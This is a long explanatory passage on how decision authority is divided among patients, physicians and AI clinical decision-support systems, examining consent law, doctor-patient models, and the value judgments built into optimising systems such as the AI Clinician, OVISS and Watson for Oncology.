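# Physician and patient authority over clinical decisions that AI systems help optimise

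## What is decision authority in medicine, and who holds it?

Medical care involves many decisions, such as whether to order a scan, which drug to start, whether to operate and when to stop treatment. Clinicians now make some of them with the help of artificial intelligence. A clinical decision support system is software whose prediction, ranking or recommendation informs a decision about a patient's care. Most AI versions use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in many past cases and applies them to a new one. Developers may build such a system to optimise a quantity such as the chance that a patient is alive after 90 days. Whether the doctor and patient still decide after the software produces its output depends on what deciding means.

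Decision authority is the recognised right to decide what will be done, whether or not one knows best. Four other things usually accompany it. A source has epistemic authority on a question when others have good reason to accept its judgment. A pathologist has it about tissue, and a well-tested risk model may have it about survival odds. Autonomy is the capacity to choose according to one's own values, with adequate understanding and without undue pressure. Responsibility means having to answer for what happens, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), an overview of the field, ties it to how far a person could control and foresee the outcome. Practical control is the mere ability to make something happen or to stop it.

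All five can diverge in a single operation. Suppose a woman of 35 agrees to the removal of an ovarian cyst and tells her surgeon not to take the ovary. During surgery the cyst looks suspicious, and a pathologist who examines a frozen sample reports probable cancer. The pathologist has epistemic authority. The trainee holding the instruments has practical control, since the patient is asleep and cannot object. The supervising consultant bears responsibility for the operation. The patient still has decision authority over the ovary, but her autonomy may have been weak if she refused its removal because she believed that losing one ovary would leave her infertile and nobody corrected her. In that case the team has a reason to wake her, correct the mistake and ask again, but no authority to decide for her.

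The same distinctions apply to software. A system that predicts well can have epistemic authority even if no one has given it the right to decide, and a program connected to an infusion pump can have practical control even if there is no good reason to trust its output. An argument that a system should decide because it is more accurate therefore needs a further premise about who has the right to decide.

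### The division of authority before AI

Medical ethics and law in many countries split decision authority between clinician and patient. The clinician determines which options are medically reasonable, and the patient chooses among them and may refuse them all. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, sets out both roles in *Decision making and consent*, in force since November 2020. The guidance requires doctors to respect a patient's right to decide, including the right to choose no action. If the choice seems out of character, the doctor may check that the patient has understood, but an unwise choice does not prove that the patient lacks capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision.

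A patient has no right to demand a treatment. The General Medical Council's *What to do if you disagree with a patient’s decision* advises doctors to explore the reasons for a request that seems contrary to the patient's clinical interests. A doctor who still thinks the treatment would not serve the patient's needs should not provide it, but should explain why and look for other options. In effect, the doctor and the patient can each veto a treatment. A patient with capacity also cannot simply pass the decision to someone else. The General Medical Council tells doctors to explain that some basic information is necessary before treatment can start.

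The two halves rest on different grounds. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a patient may decide against all reason, because the point of the right is to let people live by their own values. A physician has no such licence. Physicians have professional discretion because general rules never fit every individual case, and someone with the relevant knowledge has to adapt treatment to the person. The two ethicists call this a purposeful autonomy, and they accept what follows from it: if some other means serves patients better, physicians' discretion may rightly shrink. (They treat a doctor's freedom of conscience, for instance to decline to perform abortions, as a separate matter that AI leaves untouched.)

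Because of this asymmetry, proof that an AI system improves care counts against a clinician's freedom to ignore it, but not against a patient's freedom to refuse what it recommends. Even so, Funer and Wiesing hold that a physician with grounds to think a recommendation is not the best for the individual patient has the right, and sometimes the duty, to depart from it.

### Informed consent and the standard of care

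Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to a medical intervention after receiving the information that the decision requires. The standard of care is the skill and care that a reasonably careful clinician would use in the same circumstances. Zhang (2026) explains in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* that courts judge treatment by whether a comparable physician would have done the same, and disclosure by whether the patient received the information that mattered to the choice.

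A Chinese court found that a hospital had wronged a patient even though the diagnosis and surgery were appropriate. In 1999 surgeons removed a fatty lump from the patient's left eye, and the eyelid drooped afterwards. The hospital had not clearly warned that the operation could rupture the muscle that raises the lid, so the patient had lost the opportunity to decide whether to go ahead.

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) dates the American patient-centred test of disclosure to *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972. Before the 1970s, the standard followed physicians' own view of what to disclose; since then, the emphasis has been on the facts patients need to apply their own values. Zhang recommends the Australian test, which requires a doctor to volunteer what an average patient would find important and to respond to the concerns of the particular patient.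 There is still disagreement about whether the use of AI is one of the facts a doctor must disclose.

The requirement for consent has narrow exceptions. Physicians may treat before obtaining consent in an emergency where delay could cause irreversible harm. China's Civil Code requires that the emergency be genuine, that consent cannot be obtained from the patient or close relatives, and that the official in charge of the institution approve. Withholding information from patients is even harder to justify. The General Medical Council allows it only in very exceptional circumstances, where disclosure would cause serious harm, and does not count the possibility that the patient might become upset or refuse treatment as serious harm.

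### Four models of the doctor-patient relationship

Within these legal limits, doctors and patients can relate to each other in different ways. The Emanuels described four, and the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* still draws on them. Their running example is a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour that has not reached the lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. Removing only the lump and then giving radiation offers the same overall survival as removing the whole breast, about 80% at ten years on the figures of the time. The value of adding chemotherapy is uncertain.

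In the paternalistic model, the physician decides. The model assumes that doctor and patient share objective criteria for what is best, so the doctor can select the information that will encourage consent and expect the patient to be grateful later. For example, the doctor tells a woman with cancer that the radiation therapist is already on the way, and that the possible extra years are worth some months of hardship from chemotherapy. Ethicists distinguish soft paternalism, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes as overriding the wishes of someone whose capacity or information is reduced, from hard paternalism, which overrides the wishes of a competent and informed adult.

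In the informative model, the physician supplies facts and the patient decides. For example, the physician tells a woman with breast cancer the survival figures, the 30% to 40% chance that a tumour will recur in the breast without radiation, and the conflicting results on chemotherapy. The physician doesn't recommend a treatment, because that might interfere with her control over the decision.

The interpretive physician gives the same facts and leaves the choice to the patient, but also helps her work out what she wants, on the view that people's values are often half-formed and in conflict. The doctor might suggest that she wants to fight the cancer but also to keep a healthy self-image and time outside hospital, and then ask whether that is right. Those aims would favour radiation without chemotherapy.

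In the deliberative model, too, the patient makes the final decision, but the physician argues about which health-related values deserve priority. Here the physician recommends radiation and a trial of chemotherapy, partly because the trial would help women who fall ill in future.

Only the paternalistic model gives the physician authority over the decision. The informative, interpretive and deliberative models leave that authority with the patient and differ in how much epistemic authority the physician claims. An informative physician claims it over medical facts only, an interpretive physician also claims some insight into what the patient values, and a deliberative physician claims some insight into what is worth valuing.

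The Emanuels favour the deliberative model. They object to the informative model, which they thought dominant in American law and bioethics, on the grounds that people rarely arrive with fixed and known values, and that autonomy includes the ability to reflect on one's desires and change them. They worry that under the interpretive model a hurried doctor may impose personal values while claiming to articulate the patient's. They acknowledge two objections to the deliberative model: physicians have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and patients come for treatment rather than moral discussion. They reply that persuasion differs from imposition and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values. This reply protects the patient's formal right to decide, but it is less convincing for a frightened patient who cannot easily tell strong advice from an instruction.

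The Emanuels do not apply the deliberative model everywhere. They accept paternalism in emergencies, and think that simply giving information may be justified during a single visit to a walk-in clinic. Their example for the interpretive approach is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned, and who relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025) describes attempts to make GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, emulate the Emanuels' models, so the choice of physician-patient model is now partly a design decision.

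### Shared decision-making

Shared decision-making means that clinician and patient choose together, based on the best evidence and the patient's preferences. In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) set out three steps for doing this in ordinary consultations. In "choice talk", the clinician makes sure the patient knows that reasonable alternatives exist. In "option talk", the clinician explains the harms and benefits of each alternative, often using a decision aid such as a leaflet or video. In "decision talk", the clinician helps the patient consider their preferences and decide what is best. Patients may need time between these steps, and may want to consult family and friends. A 2017 revision replaced choice talk with "team talk", in which the clinician invites the patient into a partnership (*From consultation to choice*, 2026).

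Elwyn and colleagues cite 86 randomised trials of decision aids in which patients gained knowledge and confidence, participated more actively and, in many situations, chose more conservative treatment. These trials are more direct evidence for informing patients than for sharing authority with them. The model also guards against doctors handing over the whole burden of a decision and leaving patients feeling abandoned.

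Scholars disagree about how much authority is shared. The Emanuels objected that earlier accounts, in which the doctor supplies facts and the patient supplies values, merely renamed the informative model. *A Qualitative Comparative Study of the Doctor-Patient Relationship Model and Decision-Making Style* (2026), which covers Chinese and Japanese doctors, classes the interpretive model as a narrow form of shared decision-making and the deliberative model as a broad one. In *AI and shared decision-making* (2026), Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues describe a process that shares decisional authority as well as information, and that suits situations with two or more medically reasonable choices. None of these accounts provides a new rule for deadlock. If the doctor and patient cannot agree, the patient can still refuse a treatment and the doctor can still decline to provide it.

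### Four roles for an AI system

Zhang sorts medical AI into four roles, according to how much the system contributes to the clinical decision and how much it changes the relationship between doctor and patient. The scale is a proposal for Chinese law, but it is also useful elsewhere.

| Role | Example | What remains for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Voice-to-text software that writes up the medical record | Makes every clinical decision and checks the record before signing it |
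| Adviser | A stroke-imaging platform at Beijing Tiantan Hospital that distinguishes bleeding from blocked blood flow on CT scans and estimates the probability that a bleed will expand | Reviews the output, decides whether to adopt it and records the reasons |
| Collaborator | An intensive-care system at Tianjin Haihe Hospital that issues alerts and proposes interventions; a smart pump gives the drug after the physician confirms | Confirms or rejects the intervention, oversees the process and explains it to the patient |
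| Autonomous system | A highly automated surgical robot working within a defined scenario | Authorises its use in advance, takes over if something goes wrong and audits the logs afterwards |

Zhang holds that at the collaborator level the physician no longer retains final decision authority, and that part of the responsibility passes to the well-informed patient. The Tianjin example does not support this. The pump waits for a physician's confirmation, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop, so the physician keeps the right to refuse. The physician's influence over the outcome may have changed, however, because the proposal arrives ready-made. Giorgetti and colleagues likewise describe AI systems as potential co-decision makers, a phrase that fits the systems' influence better than their decision rights.

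An autonomous system has practical control over clinical decisions, which take effect without a clinician's prior approval. Zhang still rejects legal personhood for AI, and would limit this control by requiring the patient's specific authorisation beforehand and a physician who can halt the system at any time.

### Three tests of a physician's authority

A physician's right to overrule an AI system is of little use if the physician cannot exercise it. Funer and Wiesing set out three conditions for exercising it, modelled on those for a patient's valid choice: information, competence and voluntariness. A particular workflow can be checked against each condition.

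Clinicians need to be able to find out enough about an AI system's output to judge whether it suits the patient. Someone must first evaluate the tool, its training data and the evidence that it benefits patients. The clinician then needs to know the tool's weaknesses, such as patient groups with little training data or facts about the patient that the system never received. A workflow that displays only a score, with nothing about its limits, does not give the clinician enough information to make this judgement. Funer and Wiesing do not require clinicians to understand the algorithm fully. Doctors used aspirin for decades because it helped patients, before anyone could explain how it worked. But an explanation helps when the output contradicts a clinical guideline, because an overall accuracy figure does little to help the doctor tell which of the two is wrong about the patient.

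To weigh an AI system's output against other evidence and explain the result to the patient, a clinician needs, among other things, to know the system's error rates, the quality of its input data and the task it was built for, and to notice how it affects their own abilities. Disagreeing with the system also demands more than agreeing with it. Drawing on experience outside healthcare, Funer and Wiesing report that a person who disputes an AI recommendation often has to produce far more and better evidence than went into it. A doctor who cannot do so may have to present two conflicting recommendations to the patient, who is no better placed to choose between them.

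*Can the clinician set the output aside, in the time available and without penalty?* Funer and Wiesing know of nobody who calls for a formal duty to follow AI recommendations. But they worry that having too few staff to review the output properly, payment schemes that make a second look costly, and fear of a lawsuit after departing from the recommendation could turn advice into something close to a command. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven hospital physicians in Germany with first-hand experience of an AI adviser on antibiotics for sepsis. All seven thought that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers, and most expected no loss of autonomy. Yet one imagined health insurers pressing doctors to listen to the AI, and another said that a contrary output would make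 them doubt themselves. The physicians were volunteers in a trial run of the interview guide, so the study shows that some users have these worries but not how common they are.

A workflow has to pass all three tests. In the Tianjin unit, for example, the confirmation step protects the physician's authority only if the physician knows what the alert is based on, can judge the proposed intervention against the patient's condition and wishes, and has time to reject it during a busy night shift. Funer and Wiesing warn against systems that formally require a medical review that the physician is not capable of carrying out. The physician is then still accountable for the decision but has no real means of making it.

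## Which value judgments does an optimising system make before anyone decides?

A clinician needs to know what an AI system's developers were trying to achieve in order to judge whether its recommendation suits a patient. Developers express their aim as an objective function, the quantity that the system tries to maximise or minimise. They can learn from medical data how a treatment affects survival, pain or cost, but not which of these matters most or how much of one is worth giving up for another. They have to decide this before the system can rank any options, usually long before the patient falls ill.

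### Where values enter

Developers start by choosing an outcome, and a poor choice can defeat the purpose of the system. Some American health programmes used an algorithm to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but it used past medical spending to measure need. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains that insured Black patients used services less than white patients, perhaps because of obstacles to access or distrust, so their spending understated how ill they were. Fewer of them entered the programmes than equally sick white patients. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, describe the same mistake. More accurate predictions of spending would not have helped, because spending was the wrong target.

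Most treatments cause some harm, so developers need weights for benefit and harm. A drug might add two months of life on average but leave some patients with permanent numbness in their hands. A system that counts only survival gives the numbness a weight of zero, which is a judgment about how much numbness matters, even if nobody on the development team discussed it.

The time horizon matters because benefits and harms arrive at different times. An operation with a high risk of early death may look worse than tablets when judged at 30 days but better at five years. A patient who wants to attend a wedding next month and a patient with young children might reasonably choose different horizons.

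A system that estimates risk also needs a threshold for action. If the estimate is 15%, somebody has to decide whether that is high enough to justify treatment.

Finally, a system can rank only the options its developers include. If they include three chemotherapy regimens but omit palliative care, the top-ranked regimen may not be the best choice for a patient who would rather have no chemotherapy.

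### An invented example of a ranking

In a hypothetical case, treatment A gives a patient 3.0 years of life at a quality of 0.7, and treatment B gives 2.4 years at 0.9, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than death. Multiplying years by quality gives quality-adjusted life-years, which health economists use to compare treatments that affect both the length and the quality of life.

| Measure | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ranked first |
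|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Quality-adjusted years | 3.0 × 0.7 = 2.10 | 2.4 × 0.9 = 2.16 | B |
| Alive after two years | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Quality-adjusted years if the patient rates life under A at 0.8 | 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.40 | 2.16 | A |

The medical facts are the same in every row. A developer who maximises years of life ranks A first, one who maximises quality-adjusted years ranks B first, and one who looks only at survival after two years ranks them equally.

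The quality-adjusted ranking also depends on whose quality rating is used. A's score is 3.0 times the rating for life under A, and B's score is 2.16, so the two tie when that rating is 0.72. A patient who accepts the figure for B but rates life under A above 0.72 should therefore prefer A. The default rating was 0.70, and few people could say with confidence whether a year with particular side effects is worth 0.70 or 0.72 of a healthy one. A screen that only lists B above A doesn't show how close the two are.

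Even when the patient's own rating is entered, a value judgment remains, because quality-adjusted years count each year as equally valuable whenever it comes. A father who wants above all to see his daughter finish school in two years and nine months has a good reason to choose A, even if he rates life under it at 0.6, because under B he would die before then.

### What a treatment threshold assumes

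For thresholds, decision analysts use a short formula. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease, and B the net benefit of treating someone who does. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger than the harm, and the two are equal at

p = H / (H + B)

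Whether a patient with a 15% risk should receive treatment depends on how the benefit compares with the harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm (B = 9H), the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and the patient should be treated. If the benefit is only four times the harm (B = 4H), the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%, and the patient should not. At 15%, treatment is the better choice for anyone who thinks the benefit is more than about 5.7 times the harm.

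The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of B to H from a threshold. A company that sets its software to recommend treatment at 10% has adopted a ratio of nine to one, whether or not anyone there thought about it. Two patients with the same 15% risk may have good reason to choose differently if one dreads the side effects more, since that makes H larger and B smaller for that patient. A hospital may also raise the threshold because its staff cannot handle so many alerts. That may be sensible, but the hospital is then including burdens on staff and other patients, which are not part of the individual patient's H.

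All this assumes that the risk estimate is accurate. If only 8% of patients with a score of 15% turn out to have the disease, even a well-chosen threshold of 10% will lead to treating these patients, which does them more harm than good on average.

### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the two examples above. Value judgments are harder to see when a program learns a whole course of treatment through reinforcement learning. In this method, developers define a reward, and the program searches for a policy (a rule that links each situation to an action) that earns as much reward as possible over time.

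*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known early case, the AI Clinician. The researchers built it to advise on two treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The treatments are intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when.

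The developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they used 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment, to place the patient at each step in one of 750 groups of similar patients, which are the states. The actions were 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died.

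The program used these records to estimate how often each action in each state led to each later state, and eventually to survival or death. It then improved its policy in rounds, each time calculating the expected reward from every state under the current policy and switching each state to the action with the highest expected reward. It stopped when no switch brought an improvement.

Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival partly for the reasonable aim of not optimising for short-term targets such as a normal blood pressure. But the program receives the same reward of 100 for a survivor who can never live independently again as for one who recovers fully, and it counts a patient who dies on day 91 as a success. The 25 actions do not include stopping intensive treatment, so the program could never identify patients who would be better off with comfort care.

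### Testing a policy on old records

Trying an unproven policy on patients would have been dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units. This approach, called off-policy evaluation, estimates the results of one policy from patients whom doctors treated under another. They mainly used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to cases in which the new policy would have been likely to choose the same series of treatments as the doctors did. The weighted average of the rewards estimates how the new policy would have performed.

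On a scale from −100 to +100, the estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

These results are weaker than they look. Seventy-two hours of patient records contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, they would match all 18 for about one patient in 262,000. Real matches cluster, so full matches are more common than that, but the estimate can still depend heavily on a small share of the patients.

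The policy may also look good because doctors followed it mainly in easier cases. Doctors may depart from the usual dose when they can see that a patient is deteriorating in a way the records do not capture, and such patients would die more often whatever dose they received. Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, questioned the paper within months and complained that researchers could make ambitious claims from large medical datasets with relatively little oversight. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), gave more detail about their method in a follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

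The third limitation, and the most important for the question of values, is that off-policy evaluation scores a policy by the developers' own reward. A high score can show that the policy achieves the chosen aim, but it gives no evidence that the aim was right. The second dataset did not contain 90-day survival, so the developers used survival to hospital discharge instead, which changed the time horizon halfway through the study.

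### Later systems and the timing of vasopressin

Researchers have since built many other systems for the same decisions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, divides them into those that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, those that estimate whether a patient will respond to fluid, and those that learn a treatment policy. A forecast leaves more of the value judgments to the doctor than a learned policy does, although its developers still chose what to forecast.

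Learned policies tend to favour treatment. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024), doctors gave neither fluid nor vasopressor about 25% of the time, and every learned policy chose that option less often. The difference could mean that doctors treat too little, or it could reflect a reward that counts death but not the burden of treatment.

A prominent recent example is OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a policy that chose each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait. They then tested it on data from other patients,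 including 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these 10,217 patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 when doctors started it. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the policy (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were about half as high, but the odds of needing mechanical ventilation did not differ.

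The AI Clinician learned from survival alone, but this policy's reward combined death in hospital with hourly changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They note that nobody derived these numbers from evidence, and that small rewards can add up over many hours until they outweigh a death. Before any discounting, 20 hourly reductions in norepinephrine would cancel the penalty for one death.

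Discounting makes the problem worse. A discount factor sets how much less the program values a reward that comes later. Kalimouttou and colleagues set it at 0.99 per hour, which halves the weight of a reward roughly every 69 hours. A penalty for death at the end of a 120-hour record therefore counts for about 6 points at the start, the same as six immediate reductions in norepinephrine. At 0.90, which they also tried, a reward one day away keeps only about 8% of its weight. Murray and colleagues describe the whole range from 0.90 to 0.99 as strongly long-term and would like to see lower values tested, but with hourly steps that description fits 0.99 much better than 0.90.

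The results depended on the choice of weights and horizon. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every part of the reward equally, the results were no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95, the apparent reduction in the odds of death shrank from 19% to 9%, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights made death count for even less. They recommend the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never exceed the penalty for death, to see whether the policy still looks beneficial when survival clearly comes first.

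The study also does not establish that earlier vasopressin saves lives. The researchers did not test the policy on patients prospectively, and their data lacked important facts such as the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. A hidden factor that raised both the likelihood of following the policy and the likelihood of death by about 46% could explain the whole association. Murray and colleagues add that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs offer only low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

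A randomised trial called VASSPR may settle part of the medical question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, which alternate between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reach 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of 31 July 2026. The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so it cannot show whether the individualised OVISS policy works. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review from May 2026, describes the best timing as still uncertain. Even so, the OVISS team plans to put its model into clinical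 use and then expand nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

Researchers can also use expert ratings, rather than a survival reward, to define the best treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, experts rated the quality of each combination on a treatment grid, and the highest-rated combination counted as optimal. Such ratings reflect clinical judgment that a survival figure leaves out, but they also reflect the experts' own values.

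Komorowski, who led the development of the AI Clinician, now questions survival as the sole aim. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) argues that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail or very ill patients. Records from hospitals that treated every case as reversible will bias a model towards more aggressive treatment. The viewpoint suggests using AI to identify patients who are unlikely to benefit from such treatment, so that doctors can discuss the goals of care earlier. It also warns that patients with reversible sepsis could lose a chance of survival if doctors held back. More accurate predictions of death cannot resolve this, since some patients would accept weeks of intensive care for a small chance of recovery and others would not.

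### The argument over Watson for Oncology

Ethicists had raised the same issue earlier in a debate about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. The system drew clinical details from the patient's record and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), with links to published evidence. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that such a system threatens shared decision-making. Her argument has four premises:

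1. Treatment decisions depend on values as well as clinical facts, so the best treatment for one patient may be wrong for another in the same clinical condition.
2. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's own values to drive the ranking of treatments from the start.
3. Watson ranked treatments by a single value, longer life, which was the same for every patient and which the system did not make plain.
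4. Watson did nothing to make doctors and patients notice that a value judgment was involved, so they might think that the computer had simply worked out the right answer.

McDougall concludes that such systems risk bringing back paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor who knows best. She thinks that discussing the patient's values once doctor and patient have the list comes too late, because the patient is then reacting to somebody else's ranking.

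The third premise is complicated because, by McDougall's own account, Watson presented its outcome statistics as disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. A treatment can delay a recurrence without lengthening life, so even the system's supposed single value was not entirely clear. Watson's training added further judgments. Zhang and Zhang cite reports that Watson often recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments because it was trained on hypothetical patients and the opinions of a few experts for each cancer.

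In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci makes three objections. The first is that McDougall confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning, which makes Watson sound more threatening than it is. This leaves her argument largely intact, because a ranking can put longer life above quality of life whatever we call the software that produced it.

His second objection is that McDougall underestimates personalised medicine. He says that a general argument should not depend on one version of one product, and that machine learning may be better than an overworked oncologist at taking account of many different preferences. This is a fair point about what such systems could do, but it supports her proposed remedy, because a system can use a patient's preferences only if somebody designs it to do so.

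Di Nucci's third objection is that Watson gives advice and does not make decisions. In his view, patients have a right to take part in the decision but need not help gather the evidence for it. He adds that doctors have always presented patients with ranked options. He hopes an algorithm might be more neutral than a doctor, but acknowledges in a note that programmers can build in their own biases.

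He is right that Watson left the decision with the doctor and patient, who could choose an amber treatment or none. His distinction works well for a table of survival rates and side effects, which patients can use whatever their priorities, but less well for a ranking. In the invented example, nobody can rank A and B without first deciding how to weigh length of life against quality, so the advice already includes part of what the patient is supposed to decide.

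Di Nucci ends with the opposite worry, that including the patient's point of view in a system's calculations might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical, and therefore a poor basis for shared decision-making. The risk of opacity is real, and it counts against his own second objection. A good design would show the medical outcomes separately from the patient's priorities, so that the doctor and patient can see how each affects the ranking.

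In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) turned part of the dispute into an empirical question. They noticed that Watson resembles a patient decision aid, which researchers already assess by value-congruence, meaning how well the treatment a patient chooses fits what the patient cares about. In the invented example, a study could ask patients to rate life under A before they see any ranking, then count how many who rated it above 0.72 chose A and how many who rated it below 0.72 chose B, with and without the system. A worse match with the system would be evidence for McDougall's concern.

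The measure has limits. Patients may change their stated values to fit the advice they receive, so a study should record those values before giving any advice. A doctor who correctly guessed a patient's wishes without asking would also score well, even though the patient had no part in the decision.

### Can a system adapt to each patient's values?

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which a recommender's ranking changes with the individual patient's priorities. Her precedent is urban planning software. Its designers expected bitter disagreement among the people affected, so they let each group state its own priorities and compare the plans on that basis, rather than building in one side's priorities.

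*Ethics of AI in Medicine* considers this more than is necessary. It accepts a fixed ranking if doctors understand the system's goals, know how it performs on other values that matter, and discuss both with the patient. This would be cheaper and would keep the discussion between doctor and patient, but it depends on doctors having the information. For OVISS, for example, Kalimouttou and colleagues put the reward weights in an online supplement. A doctor on a night shift is unlikely to look up how many points the system deducts for a death, and even less likely to explain it to a family.

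One practical difficulty with value-flexible design is deciding who enters the patient's values. Patients could fill in a questionnaire, but few people have practice putting a number on how they feel about nausea or disability. A doctor could enter the values after talking with the patient, but may end up entering the doctor's own, a risk the Emanuels saw in the interpretive model. Patients in septic shock are often too ill to answer, so someone else has to rely on relatives, advance written instructions or a preference predictor, which is a model that estimates what the patient would have chosen.

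The problem is harder when patients have no settled values. A woman who has just learned that she has cancer may not know whether she would trade six months of life for fewer side effects. The system still needs a number to produce a ranking, so it will use a default, which then determines the result. Asking her to set the number with a slider may produce a figure more precise than her preferences are, and she may later feel bound by it.

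It is better in such cases to show how the ranking depends on the patient's rating. In the invented example, the screen could show that A ranks first for people who rate life under it above 0.72, and B for everyone else. The doctor can then ask the patient what daily life under A would be like for her, and they can return to the question as her illness and priorities change. If one treatment ranks first for almost any plausible rating, she does not need to settle on a figure.

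A system's settings can also only reflect outcomes recorded in its data. OVISS had no information on how well survivors could think or look after themselves in the long term, so it cannot estimate which choice makes severe disability more likely. Adding more settings would not let it account for the preferences of a patient who fears such disability more than death. Developers who want patients to be able to choose which values guide the system therefore need to collect data on the relevant outcomes before they train it.

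The values are harder to find in language models such as GPT-4, because developers do not write down a weight for death or nausea. A model's tendencies in treatment advice come from its training texts, the people who rated its answers, the instructions that a company or hospital adds, and the wording of the question. Researchers can still test for these tendencies by keeping the clinical facts the same and changing only the patient's priorities. If a patient's rating of life under A rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the recommendation should change from B to A. If it stays the same, the advice does not reflect the patient's values.

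A single test of this kind is weak evidence about other models, or about the same model after an update. The instructions can matter as much as the model. The attempts to make GPT-4 imitate the Emanuels' models suggest that a hospital could change how much a patient's priorities count by editing a few lines of text that neither the patient nor the doctor sees.

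## When doctor and system disagree, whose judgment should prevail?

Doctors will sometimes disagree with a system's recommendation. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use an invented case, drafted with clinical experts, to test the main views about what to do next.

A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A hypothetical system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and is afraid to take anticoagulants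 again after bad experiences with them.

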